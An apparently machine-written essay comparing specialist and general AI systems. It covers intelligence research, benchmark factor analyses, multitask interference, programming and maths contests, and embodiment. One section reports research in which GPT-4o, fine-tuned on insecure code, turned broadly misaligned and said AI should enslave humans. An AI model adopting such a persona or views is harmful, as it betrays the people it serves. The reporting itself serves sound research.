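Suppose a learner has 1,000 hours and each task takes 100 hours to learn from scratch, so it can learn ten tasks. Now suppose 60 of the 100 hours are spent on skills that every task needs, such as reading instructions and checking for mistakes, and the learner has to acquire those skills only once. The first task still takes 100 hours, but each additional one takes 40, so the learner can learn 23 tasks in the same time.

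Sharing reduces the hours each task needs, but a 24th task would still have to take some hours from the others. If the tasks are unrelated in the strong sense, they share nothing and the limit is ten again. The argument is therefore sound for any fixed budget, but how much it matters depends on how much the tasks have in common and how large the budget is. It is decisive against a demand for infinitely many tasks, but much less so against a list of a few thousand human jobs, especially if the budget can grow.

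A shared budget also limits a collection of specialists. A company with 1,000 hours of training time has to divide them among its tasks whether it trains ten networks or one. To show that the tasks should go into separate networks, we also need to show that learning one task makes a network worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues claim this, but they accept that learning tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, so only experiments can establish which effect is larger.

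### Why do people's test scores rise together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at completing patterns of shapes. Spearman proposed that a single factor, which he called *g* for general intelligence, accounts for these correlations.

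We can calculate g from a table of test results by finding the weighted total that captures the most variance, meaning variation in people's scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Moderate correlations are enough to produce a figure in that range. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, one factor captures (1 + 9 × 0.4) ÷ 10 = 46% of the variance.

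It is much less clear what g is. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two possibilities. g might be a real quantity that affects test scores, the way a room's temperature makes all the thermometers in it give similar readings. Or it might be like an economic index, which summarises how many companies are doing but doesn't cause any of them to prosper. Only one of the three main explanations of the correlations treats g as a cause of test scores.

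**One shared resource.** Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that every task uses. Others have suggested that the resource is the brain's processing speed, brain size, or working memory capacity. This is the simplest explanation, and it accounts well for the differences between people. Its main weakness, according to van der Maas and colleagues, is that a century of research has produced no agreement about what the resource is or how it works.

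**Overlapping processes.** In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because any two tests share some of them. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, Thomson concluded that g wasn't needed to explain the correlations. Suppose the mind has 100 equally important processes whose strengths vary independently from person to person, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 processes, which gives a correlation of 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. Yet across ten tests, we would expect only about one process in a thousand to be used in all of them.

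Critics of Thomson's theory point out that g is closely related to some very narrow tests, which should use few processes under the theory. Repeating a list of digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating it backwards, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. A newer version, process-overlap theory, gives a larger role to general processes such as controlling attention. Its proponents, Kovacs and Conway (2019), conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities rather than a reflection of a single underlying one.

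**Mutual reinforcement.** The third explanation comes from ecology, where species can help each other to grow. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities do the same during childhood. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. In their model, each ability has its own limit, and these limits are unrelated to one another. With just two abilities, each one eventually settles at this level:

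final level = its own limit + *M* × final level of the other ability

where *M* is the strength of the help. Suppose *M* is 0.3 and a child's limits for vocabulary and reasoning are both 100. Both abilities then settle at about 143. If another child has a limit of 120 for vocabulary and 100 for reasoning, vocabulary reaches about 165 and reasoning about 149. The second child reasons better only because of the larger vocabulary. If the two limits vary equally and independently across many children, the final levels will have a correlation of about 0.55, even though the children have no common resource.

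We can't tell from test correlations alone which explanation is right. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a simple version of the reinforcement model predicts exactly the same correlations as a simple model with one general factor. All three explanations could also be partly true. Practice at one mental skill mainly helps closely related skills and often does little for others. That is hard to explain with any theory in which practice enlarges a resource that all tasks use. It fits the reinforcement model better, since that model needs only weak links between abilities.

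Even if g reflects a shared resource, that doesn't make it a shared budget. Working memory could help with every test without one test using up what another needs. Tasks can also compete for a budget even when abilities correlate positively across people. Suppose one family spends $3,000 a month on housing and food and another spends $6,000. The second family probably spends more on both, so the two kinds of spending correlate positively across families. Within each family, though, an extra $100 of rent means $100 less for food. Similarly, people who are good at mathematics may tend to be good at languages even if every hour a person spends on algebra leaves one hour less for French.

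### Does the brain have a general-purpose part?

Brain studies can look for a shared resource more directly. One candidate is the *multiple-demand network*, a set of regions mostly towards the front and upper back of the brain. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports that this network is active during many kinds of task, including tests of working memory, switching attention and holding back a response. Researchers have also linked it to *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

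Language depends on a different set of brain regions, mostly on the left side. According to *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks*, these regions respond to language but not to music, mathematical expressions or computer code. Damage to them impairs language but not other kinds of thought. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all mental abilities draw on a single resource.

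*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* compared the two networks directly. 52 people read sentences and lists of invented words under six conditions, which ranged from simply reading to answering questions about the meaning. The language regions responded strongly to sentences in every condition. The multiple-demand regions responded to both sentences and invented words whenever the participants had a task to do. The language regions therefore behave like a specialist in language, while the multiple-demand regions respond more to the difficulty of a task than to its subject matter.

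Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but not which ones the task needs. Researchers can investigate that by studying brain injuries. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 people with damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people on a standard test of pattern puzzles. Only patients with damage to the frontal lobes did worse, especially if the damage was on the right. This supports the idea that part of the brain is important for many kinds of reasoning, but it casts doubt on whether the whole multiple-demand network is essential, since damage further back had no such effect.

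The brain therefore seems to combine specialised parts with at least one part that serves many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues call it "a system of systems" and infer that no single system will adapt as people do. But a person's brain is a single system in the sense that matters for most definitions of AGI, because its parts develop together, share memories and control one body. Its structure suggests that a general machine might have specialised parts, but not that it would have to be several machines.

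### Do AI models have a general factor too?

Researchers have applied Spearman's method to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard test for AI) as a mental test. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

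Several analyses have found one dominant factor behind these correlations, though they disagree about its size:

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
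| Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The figures depend partly on which models and tests the researchers include. *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found three separate factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce a dominant factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and must be improved separately, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. The scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

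A common factor can be misleading. System A's ten specialists share no weights, training data or underlying ability, but suppose a separate team works on each one and raises its score by five points a year. Across the yearly versions, every correlation between the scores would be 1, and one factor would explain 100% of the variance.

The release date creates the same effect in real data. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark because the newer ones are better. Krakauer tried to correct for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so steady progress accounts for only part of the factor. But other common causes remain. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and a company with more money can improve its models on every test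 at once.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models from the year to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024. The two groups contained only eight and four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change. As further evidence of specialisation, Krakauer removed the general factor and found that the average correlation between the remaining scores was −0.24. But the method would produce a similar figure even if models had not specialised. When five tests contribute almost equally to a general factor, removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to roughly zero, which forces their average correlation to about −0.25.

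Better evidence of separate abilities comes from the second factor in Epoch AI's data. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding agents. If all abilities rose together automatically, that choice shouldn't have left Claude behind in mathematics. The factor was only borderline significant, though, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence for the contingent world. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Epoch AI found that Claude's lead in software had persisted but that the gap in mathematics might be closing.

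Some evidence points towards a common underlying ability. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. Models also write programs almost as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. These results suggest that models can apply some of what they learn to new tasks, but Epoch AI still regards the reason for the correlations as an open question.

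The choice of models limits all of these analyses. Most of the models are general-purpose products, and a highly specialised system such as AlphaFold can't take most of the tests. The general factor therefore describes differences among generalists and doesn't show whether a set of specialists would do better or worse. To find out whether abilities support each other or compete, researchers have to change what a network learns about one task and measure the effect on its performance at other tasks.

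## Does sharing one network across tasks help or hurt?

When one network learns several tasks, training on any of them changes weights that the others also use. The change can improve performance on the other tasks (transfer) or worsen it (interference). Which happens depends on how alike the tasks are, how much data each one has, and how the developers train the network.

### How two tasks change the same weights

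Training lowers a number called the *loss*, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. For every weight, the training program calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. These rates form the *gradient*, and the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *CRLoMTL* (2026) explains that developers train one network on several tasks by multiplying each task's loss by a number that reflects the task's importance, then lowering the sum. Each step is therefore the sum of the steps that the tasks would have taken on their own.

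Take a toy network with only two weights that is learning chess and translation. At some moment, training on chess alone would change the weights by (3, 1). For small steps, we can find the improvement in chess by multiplying chess's own step by the step actually taken, weight by weight, and adding the results. On its own, chess improves by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 units. Here is what happens when the program adds one of three possible steps for translation:

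| Step for translation | Combined step | Improvement in chess (10 alone) | Improvement in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (4, 3) | 15 | 10 (5 alone) |
| (−2, 2) | (1, 3) | 6 | 4 (8 alone) |
| (−6, 0) | (−3, 1) | −8 | 18 (36 alone) |

When translation's step is (1, 2), both tasks improve faster than they would alone. When it is (−2, 2), both still improve, but more slowly than they would alone. When it is (−6, 0), translation improves but chess gets worse. Researchers say that two gradients *conflict* if multiplying the matching numbers in the tasks' steps and adding the products gives a negative total. For example, chess's step of (3, 1) and translation's step of (−2, 2) give 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4.

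When tasks have unequal amounts of data, one can override another. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists this imbalance among the causes of interference, along with unlike tasks and conflicting gradients. It also cites an earlier computer vision analysis in which many seemingly related tasks did worse when one network learned them together, so apparent similarity is a poor guide to which tasks should share a network.

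*The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) summarises several remedies. GradNorm balances the sizes of the tasks' gradients. PCGrad removes the part of one task's step that opposes another's. In the toy network, it would change chess's step from (3, 1) to (2, 2), which has no immediate effect on translation because 2 × (−2) + 2 × 2 = 0. Other methods give each task some weights of its own.

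Conflicts in real networks can be mild but persistent. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) measured them in a model that learns both to understand images and to create them. The average similarity between gradients was −0.13, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) reports that improving a model in one language can make it worse in others. It also reports that the early and late layers of such models often specialize in particular languages on their own, while the middle layers serve all of them.

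It is still unclear how much of the damage comes from conflicting gradients. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) calls their role a topic of debate. It reports that when researchers gave each task its own copy of the weights whose gradients conflicted, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) began to *overfit*, or learn chance details of their training examples. The separate copies avoided the conflict but no longer benefited from the other tasks' data.

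### When does it pay to pool data?

We can work out this trade-off exactly in a much simpler case. Suppose we want to estimate the average height of twelve-year-olds in each of two towns. The true averages differ by *d*. We measure *n* children in each town, and individual heights have variance *s*.

If we treat the towns separately, the expected squared error of each estimate is s/n. If we pool all 2n measurements and use one average for both towns, chance matters only half as much, but the pooled figure tends towards a point midway between the true averages, so it is off by d/2 for each town. The two expected errors are:

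- separate: s/n
- pooled: s/(2n) + d²/4

Pooling is better only if d² is less than 2s/n. So it pays when the towns are alike or when we have measured few children. With a difference of 2 cm and a variance of 64 (a standard deviation of 8 cm), the break-even point is 32 children per town:

| Children measured per town | Error, separate | Error, pooled | Error, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 4.8 |
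| 32 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.45 |

The statistical case for specialists is that, with enough data, separate estimates are more accurate than a shared one, because giving both towns the same answer causes a 1 cm error that more measurements can't remove.

The last column shows a compromise, in which each town's estimate is mostly its own average but gives some weight to the other's. The best weight for the other town is (s/n) ÷ (2s/n + d²), which is 40% with 8 children, 25% with 32 and 10% with 128. This mixture is always more accurate than separate estimates, though the advantage shrinks as the number of children grows. Choosing the weight requires knowing roughly how different the towns are. A network with both shared and task-specific parts can do something similar. If it learns how much to share and has enough capacity for what the tasks don't have in common, it needn't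 do worse than specialist networks, even when data is plentiful.

### From pneumonia to Gato

Rich Caruana made multitask learning an established method in the 1990s. In one example, he trained a network to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk from facts known on arrival at hospital, and also to predict the results of laboratory tests that the hospital would run later. Nobody needed the test predictions, but learning them improved the risk estimates, since both depend on how ill the patient is. We would expect sharing to help here because the tasks were closely related and the data was limited.

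DeepMind's Gato went much further in 2022, with one network of about 1.2 billion weights that learned 604 tasks. On more than 450 of them, it reached at least half of an expert's score. It learned most of its control tasks, such as playing games, by imitating records of other agents, many of which had been trained on only one task.

Gato therefore showed that one fairly small set of weights can hold hundreds of skills, but not that a network learns those skills better by learning them together. The specialists, with a short program to pick the right one, could have covered the same control tasks and scored higher on many of them. A stronger test is whether training on the old tasks helps a network learn a new one. DeepMind tried this with tasks it had left out of Gato's training, with mixed results. The earlier training didn't help at all in the Atari game *Boxing*.

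### Experts inside one network

Many recent language models use only some of their weights at a time. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. For each word or piece of a word, a small router inside the layer scores the experts and runs only the few with the highest scores. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) works with two such models from the chip company NVIDIA. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion at a time, while Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. Both store ten times as many weights as they use at a time, the same ratio as in System A with its ten specialists.

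Goldfeder and colleagues treat this design as evidence for specialisation, calling it "a technological acknowledgment" that a network can't do everything well with uniformly shared weights. But running a tenth of the weights also takes roughly a tenth of the computation, which would be reason enough to use experts even if tasks never interfered with each other.

The word "expert" is also misleading, since developers don't normally assign one expert to chess and another to French. The router and the experts are trained together on the same mixed data, the choice of experts can change from one word to the next, and all requests still pass through some common layers. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, nevertheless describe the design as cooperation between several models, so whether it counts as one network or several is partly a matter of description.

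Researchers could test whether a particular model is just a set of specialists by extracting the experts it uses for chess and running them alone. If they played as well as before, the shared layers would be contributing nothing to chess, and the model would be a set of specialists stored in one file. If they played much worse, the experts would depend on what the whole network had learned. Internal specialisation counts against the idea that every task should use every weight, but it is compatible with one network learning all the tasks.

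### Does learning mathematics improve anything else?

Language models let researchers test transfer between abilities that seem very different. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first examined more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that had become good at mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other subjects.

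The researchers then ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model with 14 billion weights. They gave it further training on mathematics problems only, using two different methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to copy worked solutions by a larger model. In *reinforcement learning*, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. These are the average scores on four tests of each kind:

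| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning, such as science and coding | Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy solutions, and reinforcement learning both nearly doubled the mathematics score and improved other kinds of reasoning. But supervised fine-tuning cut the score on the remaining tasks by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised it. Some of the gains probably reflect better test-taking rather than transfer. For example, the score on a planning test rose from 11 to more than 65 under both methods, which suggests that the base model had often failed to answer in the required form. The losses under supervised fine-tuning are harder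 to dismiss, because the model could do those tasks before.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, found a similar difference in a much smaller model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on mathematics, science, logic or coding and tested it on all four. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score on the practised task by 4.0 percentage points on average and lowered scores on the others by 5.1. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the practised task by 6.8 points and scores on the others by 2.3.

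When the model learned all four tasks one after another, supervised fine-tuning left it 23.1% below its starting level on average, while reinforcement learning left it 24.9% above. Most of the decline under supervised fine-tuning came from logic, where accuracy fell from 31% to 9%. Supervised fine-tuning on all four datasets mixed together avoided this decline and produced a gain of 7.4%. So the order in which a network learns its tasks can matter more than having to learn them all.

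Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to the weights. Reinforcement learning changed them less than 1/200 as much as supervised fine-tuning did, and its changes for different tasks were almost exactly at right angles, so they hardly interfered with each other. This fits the idea that a model changes less when it learns from its own attempts than when it copies someone else's. These results explain the lack of harm better than the help, though. If the changes for mathematics and science have nothing in common, it's puzzling that training on mathematics raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%. Perhaps both subjects depend on a general habit, such as working through a problem carefully, that the model can strengthen through different weight changes.

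These experiments confirm that tasks in one network can interfere, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, but they also show that the same tasks in the same network can help each other under a different training method.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Skills in one network can also be linked in ways that nobody intended. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each followed by code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were "misaligned", meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers never wanted, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such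 answers to those questions.

In control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Because the insecure code was the same, Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind it makes the difference. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), later researchers found internal features of the model that resemble a "misaligned persona" and could raise or lower the effect by controlling them.

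The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. This is only one kind of coupling, and it concerns how a model behaves rather than how well it performs, but it is a drawback of using one set of weights. Retraining System A's coding specialist couldn't change the specialist that reads X-rays, whereas retraining System B on coding could change how it reads X-rays, so its makers would have to check for changes in tasks they hadn't meant to touch.

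### Specialists and generalists in programming contests

The most detailed comparisons of specialist and generalist systems come from competitive programming. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), secondary-school students write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each, with up to 50 submissions per problem.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's models. The first, o1, was a general reasoning model. OpenAI built a specialist, o1-ioi, from it by adding reinforcement learning on programming problems and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which solutions to submit. The third, o3, was a later general model without that procedure.

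| Model | Rating on the contest website CodeForces | Points at IOI 2024, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | Not given |
| o1-ioi (specialist) | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 (later general model) | 2724 | 395.64 |

The specialist reached the gold medal threshold of about 360 points only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. It then scored 362.14. OpenAI concluded that o3 had learned good strategies on its own, such as writing a slow but simple program to check a faster one.

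Specialised training made o1-ioi much better than the general model it came from, but o3, another general model, overtook it within months. However, o3 had received much more training computation, so the result doesn't show that generality made it better. It would have been fairer to compare o3 with a version of itself that had the same special training as o1-ioi.

Ficek and colleagues provide something closer to that comparison, because they test each NVIDIA model before and after specialising it in contest programming. With a single attempt per problem at IOI 2025, the scores were:

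| Model | Weights in use at a time | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (general) | 3 billion | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC (specialist) | 3 billion | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (general) | 55 billion | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC (specialist) | 55 billion | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.2 (general, from another developer) | Not given | 66.0% |

Each specialist beat the general model it came from. The small specialist also beat the much larger general model while using about an eighteenth as many weights at a time. But a different general model beat them all. Specialisation added 27 percentage points to the small model's score and only 5 to the large one's. The large model got less specialised training, but it also started with more of the skill that such training provides.

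Much of the small specialist's success comes from a general model. To train the specialist, NVIDIA collected 22,000 problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model that scored 55.3% on the same test, write 1.2 million worked solutions. A specialist can need little compute to run and still depend on a compute-intensive general model for its training data.

A system based on the large specialist later scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27. It used repeated rounds of attempts and feedback, and general models can benefit from extra attempts too. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level at IOI 2025 by generating many solutions and sorting them. In Ficek and colleagues' single-attempt test, the same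 model earned 40.7% of the points, well below gold. More computation per answer can therefore partly replace specialised training.

### Mathematics and proteins

In mathematics, general models caught up with specialised ones quickly. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* describes the company's 2024 entry, a pair of specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems then solved four of the six problems, one within minutes, but took up to three days on the others. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

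A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported a better result with a general model than it had achieved with its specialist systems. An advanced version of Gemini solved five of six problems and scored 35 points. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the time that human contestants get. The comparison is imperfect because the two exams had different problems and DeepMind had given this Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning.

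By July 2026 the exam could no longer separate the best systems. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the first perfect score by an AI model. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the investor Deedy Das then gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and to a system from the mathematics start-up Axiom Math. All four got full marks, 42 out of 42, so a buyer can choose between them only by price, speed or what else they can do.

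Protein structure prediction is still the standard example in favour of specialised systems, because AlphaFold's makers designed both its network and its training for that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that, as computing power grows, people will need less expert knowledge of proteins to build such a system, but they expect the system to keep benefiting from a narrow focus.

AlphaFold's success may have more to do with its data than with the limits of shared networks. General language models learn mathematics and programming from the same text as everything else. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures and comparisons of related proteins, which ordinary text hardly contains. A language model may predict protein structures badly only because it wasn't trained on this kind of data.

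AlphaFold's development also complicates the case for narrowness. The 2024 version, AlphaFold 3, covers proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its makers reported that this one network predicted how proteins bind to drugs more accurately than the leading tools built for that purpose, and did better on DNA and RNA than specialised predictors. All these molecules obey the same chemistry, and data on some of the combinations is scarce, so the example with the two towns would lead us to expect sharing to help. The example gives no reason to add an unrelated task such as laundry.

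### Best score, cost per task and cost of adding a task

A specialist can win one of these contests by being better, by being cheaper to run or by being easier to build. These are separate measures, and the results look different on each:

| Contest | Best score | Cost per task | Cost of adding the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi and o3 at IOI 2024 | o3 | o3 generated about 1,000 solutions per problem, o1-ioi 10,000 for each part of a problem | o1-ioi needed special training and a hand-made procedure; o3 needed far more general training |
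| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC and the general Ultra at IOI 2025 | Nano-CC, by 3 points | Nano-CC used 3 billion weights at a time, Ultra 55 billion | Nano-CC needed 22,000 problems and 1.2 million worked solutions |
| DeepMind's olympiad entries of 2024 and 2025 | The general model of 2025, on a different exam | Up to three days in 2024, exam time in 2025 | Experts had to translate the problems in 2024 but not in 2025 |

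Small specialists have their clearest advantage in energy use per task. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose replacing giant general models with collections of small ones, each trained on carefully chosen data from one field, such as medicine or law. They expect the energy per request to fall by orders of magnitude, enough to run such models on a phone. Meertens and colleagues point out that general-purpose designs can use a lot of energy even for narrow jobs, and that specialised systems are often more efficient at scale.

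Part of that saving comes from the specialist's small size, and a generalist can be just as small. The general Nemotron-3-Nano has as many weights as its specialised version and costs about the same per word, but specialisation more than doubled its score. A specialist is therefore cheaper for a buyer who needs a fixed level of skill in one subject, because a smaller model is good enough.

The saving from using a specialist also has to cover the cost of building it. If a general model costs 10 cents per request and a specialist costs 1 cent, a specialist that takes $90,000 to build pays for itself after a million requests. A popular translation service may handle that many in a few days. But for a thousand rare tasks with 10,000 requests each, building the specialists would cost $90 million and save only $900,000. The economic case for a generalist that can already do the tasks tolerably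 well gets stronger as the range of tasks widens and each one comes up less often.

Adding tasks to a generalist also takes work. A written instruction is sometimes enough, but if the network needs more training, its developers have to check that it has kept its old skills. A cautious developer who adds 100 tasks one at a time, and tests every task in the network after each addition, runs 5,050 tests, while 100 separate specialists need only 100. Belova and colleagues count this as an advantage of small models, because an organisation can replace one without retraining the rest. Developers of a single network can avoid much of the testing by adding many tasks in one round of training, which also reduces forgetting, but they have to keep the old training data and pay to train on it again.

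## Does generality require a common body, or doing several things at once?

An antelope at a waterhole may be thirsty, hungry and within sight of a lion, but it has only one body, so it can't drink, graze and run at the same time. Researchers call the problem of choosing which to do *action selection*.

Language models mostly avoid this problem, because their owners can run thousands of copies at once. The tasks share the same weights but don't compete for time or a body. A definition of AGI could require shared weights without requiring shared time or a shared body, or the reverse.

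### Should a general intelligence be able to make coffee?

The best-known demand for physical skill comes from a prediction by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. He told a Brazilian magazine that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee", according to Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007). Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* turned the remark into a test. A robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home it has never entered, finds the bell or knocks, and must make coffee in the unfamiliar kitchen.

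The meeting's participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow program could. The coffee test fits that purpose well, because nobody can program a robot in advance with the layout of every kitchen. It is a much weaker test of breadth, because a robot that could make coffee in any home but do nothing else would pass. Its proposer called it only a *pons asinorum*, an early hurdle that separates beginners from those who can go further.

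Robots are getting closer to passing. *π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, presents a robot that cleans kitchens and bedrooms in homes it has never seen. Adcock (2026), chief executive of the robot company Figure, announced in September that its humanoid had worked in 30 rented homes without any new training. Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that HALO, a system Apple trained in 1,000 virtual homes, had a 91% success rate in unfamiliar real interiors. The work behind such machines can be very repetitive. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day guiding a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee.

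Supporters of *embodied cognition* go further than Wozniak, arguing that intelligence depends on having a body. *Defining AI Agents* contrasts two traditions. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held in 1976 that a system for manipulating symbols has everything needed for general intelligent action. Rodney Brooks replied that intelligence is situated in the world rather than in theorems, and develops through an agent's interaction with its surroundings. *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* gives one possible reason why a body might matter. A body receives sights, sounds and other signals at once, and an agent with limited computation has to select and combine them before it can act. The need to do so could produce abilities such as memory and planning.

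The main argument against requiring physical skill is that we don't require it of people. Someone who is paralysed from the neck down can practise law, write novels or prove theorems, and nobody would say they lack general intelligence. A supporter of embodiment can reply that the person still sees and hears, and may have learned much through movement earlier in life. But on that view the body is a possible route to intelligence rather than a part of it, so a machine that reached the same abilities by another route would qualify.

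Most current definitions of AGI are consistent with this, since they cover only cognitive tasks, and none of the eight in the earlier table clearly requires a single body. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that these definitions are not general at all because they exclude tasks such as walking, but their objection concerns the range of tasks, not the number of bodies that perform them.

### One body with four needs

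An agent with one body and several needs could have one learner that looks after them all or a separate learner for each. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared the two designs in a simulated grid. The grid holds four resources, which we can think of as food, water, warmth and salt, each concentrated in a different corner. The agent starts in the middle and sees only the squares around it. Its internal level of each resource falls slightly with every step and rises when it stands where that resource is plentiful. It has to keep all four levels close to a target of 5, so it can't stay in one corner.

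The single learner was one neural network, which earned a reward when the four levels taken together moved closer to their targets. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded for only one level. Both designs had about 1.09 million weights in total, so neither had an advantage in size. At each step, the four networks score every possible move, and the agent makes the move with the highest total. Here is a simplified case with two needs and three moves:

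| Move | Food network's score | Water network's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| South | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| East | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The agent goes east, although neither network ranks east first.

The modular agent learned sooner to keep its levels steady and needed hardly any deliberate exploration. Learners of this kind normally make random moves at first to discover what the world contains, and the single learner did better the longer this phase lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well or better with a phase of one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one need provides exploration that helps the agent learn about the others. When thirst determines the action, the agent goes to places that the food network would never have chosen, and the food network learns from what happens there. *Artificial Development by Reinforcement Learning Can Benefit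 From Multiple Motivations* made the same point earlier.

The researchers then fixed one level at 20 for both agents halfway through training. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

This last result may have more to do with the reward than with the weights. The single learner's reward is the fall in a quantity called *drive*:

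drive = √(sum of the fourth powers of the distances from target)

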